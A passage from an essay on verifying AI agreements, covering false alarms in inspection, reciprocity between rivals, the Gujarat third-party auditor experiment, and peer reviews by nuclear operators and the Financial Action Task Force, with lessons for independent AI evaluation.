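Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never makes an innocent state look guilty. They note that a modest number of false alarms would not change their conclusions, but that a high number would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished.

Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 deployments, of which 50 (5%) violate a rule. The test detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant deployments. It raises 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are true. An inspector who penalized every flagged deployment would be wrong more than twice as often as right, even though the test sounds fairly accurate.

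A second test that is just as accurate, with errors independent of the first test's, will confirm 32 of the true alarms and about 10 of the false ones. About 77% of the confirmed alarms will then be true, but the inspector will miss 18 of the 50 violations, up from 10. Running the same test again might achieve nothing, because a software bug that caused the first false alarm could easily cause another.

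False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the advantage of complying. If an inspection wrongly flags a compliant developer 10% of the time, and every alarm brings the full penalty, the inspector in the original game must inspect about 48% of the time instead of 40% to deter violations. It makes sense to penalize only confirmed violations.

### Reciprocity as exchange and as threat

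Two rivals can each accept inspection in exchange for inspecting the other. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences has published this argument about nuclear treaties, in which a country accepts some risk so that its treaty partner will commit to limiting its own forces. In the appendix to their paper, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that can both arm, and their main results still hold. Reciprocity gives each side a reason to accept inspection, but it doesn't remove the risk of being inspected.

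Reciprocity also works as a threat, because if one side bars inspectors, the other can do the same, and both lose the information. The threat is strongest when both sides depend on the inspections about equally. When Russia barred American inspectors, the United States still had its satellites and years of data. The threat works in much the same way between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both had advanced models to test in 2025, but a small developer that threatened to withdraw access to its model might not worry either of them.

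When two parties give each other equal access, the one with more secrets loses more. During the Cold War, American officials believed their country was at a disadvantage because it was so open that the Soviet Union could learn a great deal about it without inspectors. The United States therefore wanted inspections more than the Soviet Union did. AI has a similar imbalance. American testers can already download the weights of leading Chinese models, while the leading American developers keep theirs private, so an exchange of weights would reveal far more to China than to the United States.

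A large lead in capability also weakens reciprocity. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China warn each other before large training runs. Both might welcome this if they fear surprises and expect to stay close in capability. But if a lead could give one country a lasting advantage, the leader would have little reason to reveal its plans. The decision depends on how much each government thinks a few months are worth, so estimates that Chinese models are only months behind do not settle the question.

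The two sides don't have to exchange the same thing. An article in War on the Rocks questions the assumption that arms control must preserve parity and symmetry. China in effect allowed inspection of the audit files in exchange for its companies' access to American investors, but rival militaries have nothing so obvious to trade.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that the terms of a review can change conduct comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to submit an annual audit, but they chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant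 cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
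- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, only 7% of their readings exceeded the limit, compared with 59% of the readings that independent engineers took at the same plants. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

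The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the rules changed the auditors' behaviour rather than simply bringing in more honest firms.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real, including the plants' records of earlier violations.

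The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. The worst polluters cleaned up because an honest report could shut them down. In terms of the inspection game, the new rules raised the chance of detection for every plant, but the expected penalty was large only for the worst offenders.

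### What carries over from factories to AI

The experiment is a strong argument against letting an AI developer choose and pay its own auditor. It also suggests that refusing the developer's money, as METR does, may not make an evaluator independent enough, because the Gujarat plants lost the power to choose a more lenient auditor as well as to pay one. Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped, but they did not assign it at random.

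Copying the whole package would be difficult. Two engineers can measure the same pollutant with the same equipment and compare numbers, but two teams looking for deception in an AI model may use different methods and disagree for honest reasons. A bonus for matching the second team could therefore lead evaluators to avoid unusual findings. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while there are few leading AI developers and few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would often send an evaluator back to a company it already knew well.

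The Gujarat regulator could also cut off a factory's electricity, and no authority with comparable power backs the voluntary AI reviews of 2026. The European Commission, with its powers under the AI Act, may be the closest match. Two rival governments have no common regulator to assign auditors or run a central fund, so the experiment offers much less guidance for inspections between them.

### Reviews by peers

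Some industries and governments review one another without a common regulator, but the evidence that this changes conduct is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It sends engineers from other operators to examine a member's plant and gives the plant a confidential report. Operators have a selfish reason to help, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. It is hard to tell whether the reviews make plants safer, because the association reviews all its members, which leaves no comparable group of unreviewed plants. Plants have also had new equipment, better training and stricter national rules since Chernobyl, and any of these could explain an improvement.

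The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, organises similar reviews of countries' controls on money laundering. Officials from other countries help assess the laws and how well they work. The body publishes its reports and a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks may become more cautious about a listed country, so the country can suffer even if no government imposes a penalty.

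Countries often pass new laws to get off the grey list, but these laws are hard to attribute to peer review. The task force lists countries with weak controls, which have the most room to improve and may already be under pressure from lenders or trading partners. A government can also pass a law and do little to enforce it.

AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' motive, since a serious incident at one company can bring stricter rules for all. But they compete much more directly, which makes visits from a rival's engineers harder to accept. Confidential reports might encourage them to be candid, but would give outside governments and customers no evidence.

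The task force's method seems better suited to governments reviewing each other's oversight of AI. American and Chinese officials could assess whether each country requires its developers to report serious incidents, and whether the reports arrive, without either country opening its laboratories or military networks to the other. Such a review would test whether each government could find out what a particular deployment was doing, though the reviewers would not find this out themselves.
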